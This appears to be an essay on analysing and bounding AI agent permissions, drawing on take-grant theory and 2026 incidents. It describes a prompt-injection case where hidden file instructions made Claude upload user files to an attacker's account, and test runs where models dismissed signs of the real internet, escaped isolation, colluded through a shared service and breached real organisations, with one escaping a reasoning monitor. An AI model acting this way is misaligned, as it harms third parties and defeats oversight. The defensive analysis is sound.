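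Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, and that informal arguments tend to overlook these interactions. They studied a restricted system, now called the take-grant model, in which a program can decide security quickly.

The model represents permissions as arrows between items. A "take" arrow from A to B lets A take any permission that B holds. A "grant" arrow lets A give B any permission that A holds. Active items, such as users and programs, can also create new items and give up permissions, but they can't change the diagram in any other way.

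Suppose an agent has a grant arrow to a build server, and the build server can publish to the live website. The agent can give the build server permissions but can't take any from it, so the website appears to be out of reach. An example with the same structure in Snyder's *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980) shows that four steps are enough to reach it:

1. The agent creates a folder, with permission to take from it and grant to it.
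2. The agent gives the build server permission to grant to the folder.
3. The build server puts its publishing permission in the folder.
4. The agent takes the publishing permission from the folder.

The build server has to cooperate in the third step, but an attacker may be able to trick it into cooperating. A designer can know that the sequence exists without discovering it. The agent can acquire the permission if something already holds it and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects the two. A program can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the diagram. Snyder also showed how to calculate the smallest number of participants that must act. In this example the number is two, so an attacker who controls the agent has to trick only one other program.

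Information can leak even when permissions don't change. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop gives the example of someone showing a document to a user who has no permission to read it. Similarly, a build server could copy customer data into a log that the agent is allowed to read. Bishop therefore adds a second set of rules that trace where information can flow.

Small changes can make a system impossible to analyse in general. Bishop reports that in systems where nobody can delete or withdraw anything, a procedure can always determine whether a permission will leak, provided each command checks for only one permission. If commands can check for two, no procedure works for every such system.

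An agent's permissions should be simple enough to analyse. The easiest way to achieve this is to stop the agent from creating accounts or keys and from passing on permissions. If it needs to start other agents, it can follow two restrictions from another model Bishop describes, in which the question can always be answered. A new item never has more permissions than its creator, and no type of item can create another type that could then create the first, directly or through other types. A coding agent could then start a search agent, but the search agent could not start another coding agent. These restrictions make agents less flexible, and some legitimate jobs will need a person to set up access first.

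Older systems may be too complicated to redesign, but the thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concludes that an extended Take-Grant model can be used to find security flaws in existing systems. Bishop distinguishes a safe model, in which the forbidden transfer can't happen, from a secure system, which must also implement the model correctly. Proofs that a real system implements its model correctly are much rarer than proofs that a model is safe.

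### Permissions that an inventory misses

Even an exact analysis gives the wrong answer if the list of permissions is wrong. The list can be wrong because people often approve systems separately and connect them later. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) considers networks of computers that have each passed a security assessment. An attacker may be able to move secret data across such a network in stages, without defeating any computer secure enough to be trusted with the whole transfer. The paper gives an efficient test for this, but the test works only when applied to the whole network. A company could make the same mistake by approving a research agent and an email agent separately, then letting them share a folder.

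Tools can also change after approval. A reviewer can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change what it does at any time. Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools in its directory and advises people to try any others on fake data first. OpenAI recommends listing in the threat model the changes that should trigger a new review.

The list of what an agent reads can be incomplete too. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added distinctive text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

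In another case, Anthropic had listed the right permission but misunderstood how much it allowed. Cowork, its agent for office work, could contact only approved internet addresses, including that of Anthropic's own model service, which Cowork needs to work. An outsider reported that an attacker could put hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder, along with a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The program guarding the network let the upload through because it checked only the address, which was on the list.

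Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now considers each entry a "capability grant" that covers every function available at the address. An accurate inventory would have listed Cowork's ability to upload files to any Anthropic account, which would have made the danger much easier to see. OpenAI similarly warns that a connection to a tool is not permission to use everything the tool offers.

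To fix the problem, Anthropic added a program inside Cowork's virtual machine that inspects requests to the model service. It accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The program has to run inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer's software. Other approved addresses that accept uploads would need similar checks.

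### Missing boundaries in the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The companies had assumed boundaries that did not exist or did not hold.

| Tests | Boundary the company assumed | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Models could not reach the internet | The connection was open |
| OpenAI's | Agents could not reach the internet | They shared a service that was online |
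| OpenAI's | Agents could not communicate with one another | The service did not keep its users apart |

In Anthropic's tests, models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left the machines online. In one incident, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

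In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, bringing the total to four models and seven runs. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But it also attributes them partly to the models' behavior, since the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions to complete their tasks.

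The false statement in the prompts may have made that evidence easier to dismiss, and it could also have undermined a later layer. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service, which was online so that it could download packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested the sandbox, but that the package service contained flaws nobody knew about. In July, agents used the service to communicate and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

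METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the communication and about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR believes the package service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart.

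In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents get past their boundaries by communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was. The company rebuilt the package service and resumed the tests. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuild. The company had closed a known route, but the agents still shared a service that was online.

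### What an assume-breach review would have caught

A document review of Anthropic's tests would probably have repeated the mistake, because neither Anthropic nor its partner knew the machines were online. A reviewer who tried to open a web page from inside the test environment would have discovered the connection at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

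The reviewer would also have had to look beyond the data inside the environment, which was all fictional and included no sensitive files. The danger came from what a skilled agent could do to other people's systems. Nobody could have listed every vulnerable computer on the internet, but a reviewer could have ruled out attacks on all of them by closing the environment's internet connection. A designer can therefore sometimes bound the worst outcome without knowing what it is.

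OpenAI's boundaries were easier to question from a diagram, which would have shown that the package service was online and that many agents used it. Reviewers who assumed that an attacker had taken over the service would have found both the route to the internet and the route between agents, even without knowing about the flaws.

The package service is easier to single out in hindsight, though. Beforehand, reviewers would have had to consider every component the agents could touch. If they had assumed that all of them would fail, they would have found no limit on the harm. Reviewers therefore have to trust some components, and it isn't obvious which. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software has held up, while the parts Anthropic built itself have failed. OpenAI's case doesn't fit that pattern, because the package service was another company's product.

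A workable compromise is to assume each component fails in turn and check whether any single failure removes a boundary. OpenAI says its new controls should meet this standard, so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself give an attacker access to the internet or to other internal networks. The standard doesn't cover attacks that defeat several components, or several failures with a shared cause.

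A review of one agent's permissions would probably also have underestimated what the group could do. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. When agents share a service, reviewers should work out what all of them could do together. Doing so might have led OpenAI to give each agent a separate copy of the service, even if nobody had predicted that hundreds would cooperate.

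### How skilled the assumed attacker should be

Designers may leave a route off the list because using it would take rare skill. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, suggests that this is no longer safe. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and tested whether models could gain administrative control of its research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

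GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that rate would be enough for an attacker who can afford a second attempt.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one group of Windows protections. The network had automated protection on each machine but no security team to respond to an attack. It was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

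A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models had no login credentials. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" in a statement Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error makes the test weaker evidence about whether the models could break in from outside. It matters less for assume-breach planning, which assumes an attacker is already inside.

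AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If specialists can misjudge this, a company deploying an agent is unlikely to do better. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to treat cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

The safeguards that AISI switched off may well stop a company's agent from carrying out an expert attack, but an attacker who controls the agent's tools can use a different model to plan the attack. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI doesn't treat that gap as a forecast of how soon open-weight models will match more recent advances. Still, a threat model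 meant to last a year should probably assume that attackers will have models with expert skill and no safeguards.

This assumption affects which limits a designer can rely on. An expert attacker may get past an internal barrier if nobody is watching, as the models did in Zero Energy. Skill helps much less if the company never stored the password the attacker wants on that machine. Where possible, a designer should remove secrets and connections rather than depend on barriers around them. A barrier that has to remain needs monitoring and someone ready to respond before the attacker gets through.

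### Exercises that start from a compromised agent

A company can check its estimate of the worst outcome by giving a tester control of the agent, with the agent's exact permissions, and measuring what the tester can reach. The tester doesn't need to find a working prompt injection. The exercise should use a copy of the system, with fake data and a harmless marker in each place the agent should not reach. The company records which markers the tester retrieves, how long it takes, when the first alert appears, and whether stopping the agent also cancels any keys the tester has copied.

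The results are most useful alongside the list from the permission method. For a coding agent, they might look like this:

| System | On the list? | Reached in the exercise? | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Yes | Yes | The danger is real, so remove the agent's access |
| Live website | Yes | No | The tester may have missed a route, so keep it on the list |
| Payroll folder | No | Yes | The list is wrong, so find the missing permission |
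| Backup archive | No | No | It may be out of reach, but the exercise doesn't prove it |

The payroll folder is the most important result because it shows that the company underestimated the worst outcome. An internet connection from Anthropic's test environment would have been a similar result. An exercise can't show that an estimate is high enough, since a better tester might get further.

The tester should be at least as skilled as the attacker the company is worried about, which may mean using a strong model. Anthropic advises evaluation partners that, before testing a model, they have it look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model should stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI is investing in using its models to continuously test its isolation against simulated attacks. Where agents share services, the exercise should also start with several agents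 compromised at once.

A few attempts are not enough to test a system that will run thousands of times. Suppose an agent escapes in one run in 1,000. An exercise with ten runs has only about a 1% chance of revealing this, but an evaluation with 10,000 runs would produce about ten escapes. Anthropic recommends testing at length for this reason.

AISI plans to test two starting positions separately in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one inside. A company could do the same with an agent. A test from outside would measure how hard it is to take control of the agent through the messages and documents it reads. A second test would assume the attacker already controls the agent and measure what they could do next. If the company ran only the outside test, a well-trained model might resist every attack, and the company would learn nothing about what an attacker could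 do with the agent's permissions.

These exercises can be dangerous, since the 2026 incidents all happened during tests. Anthropic recommends close human supervision, no internet access and, ideally, a second sandbox around the one being tested. Before the model is given any instructions to escape, someone should check the outer sandbox by trying to reach the internet from inside it.
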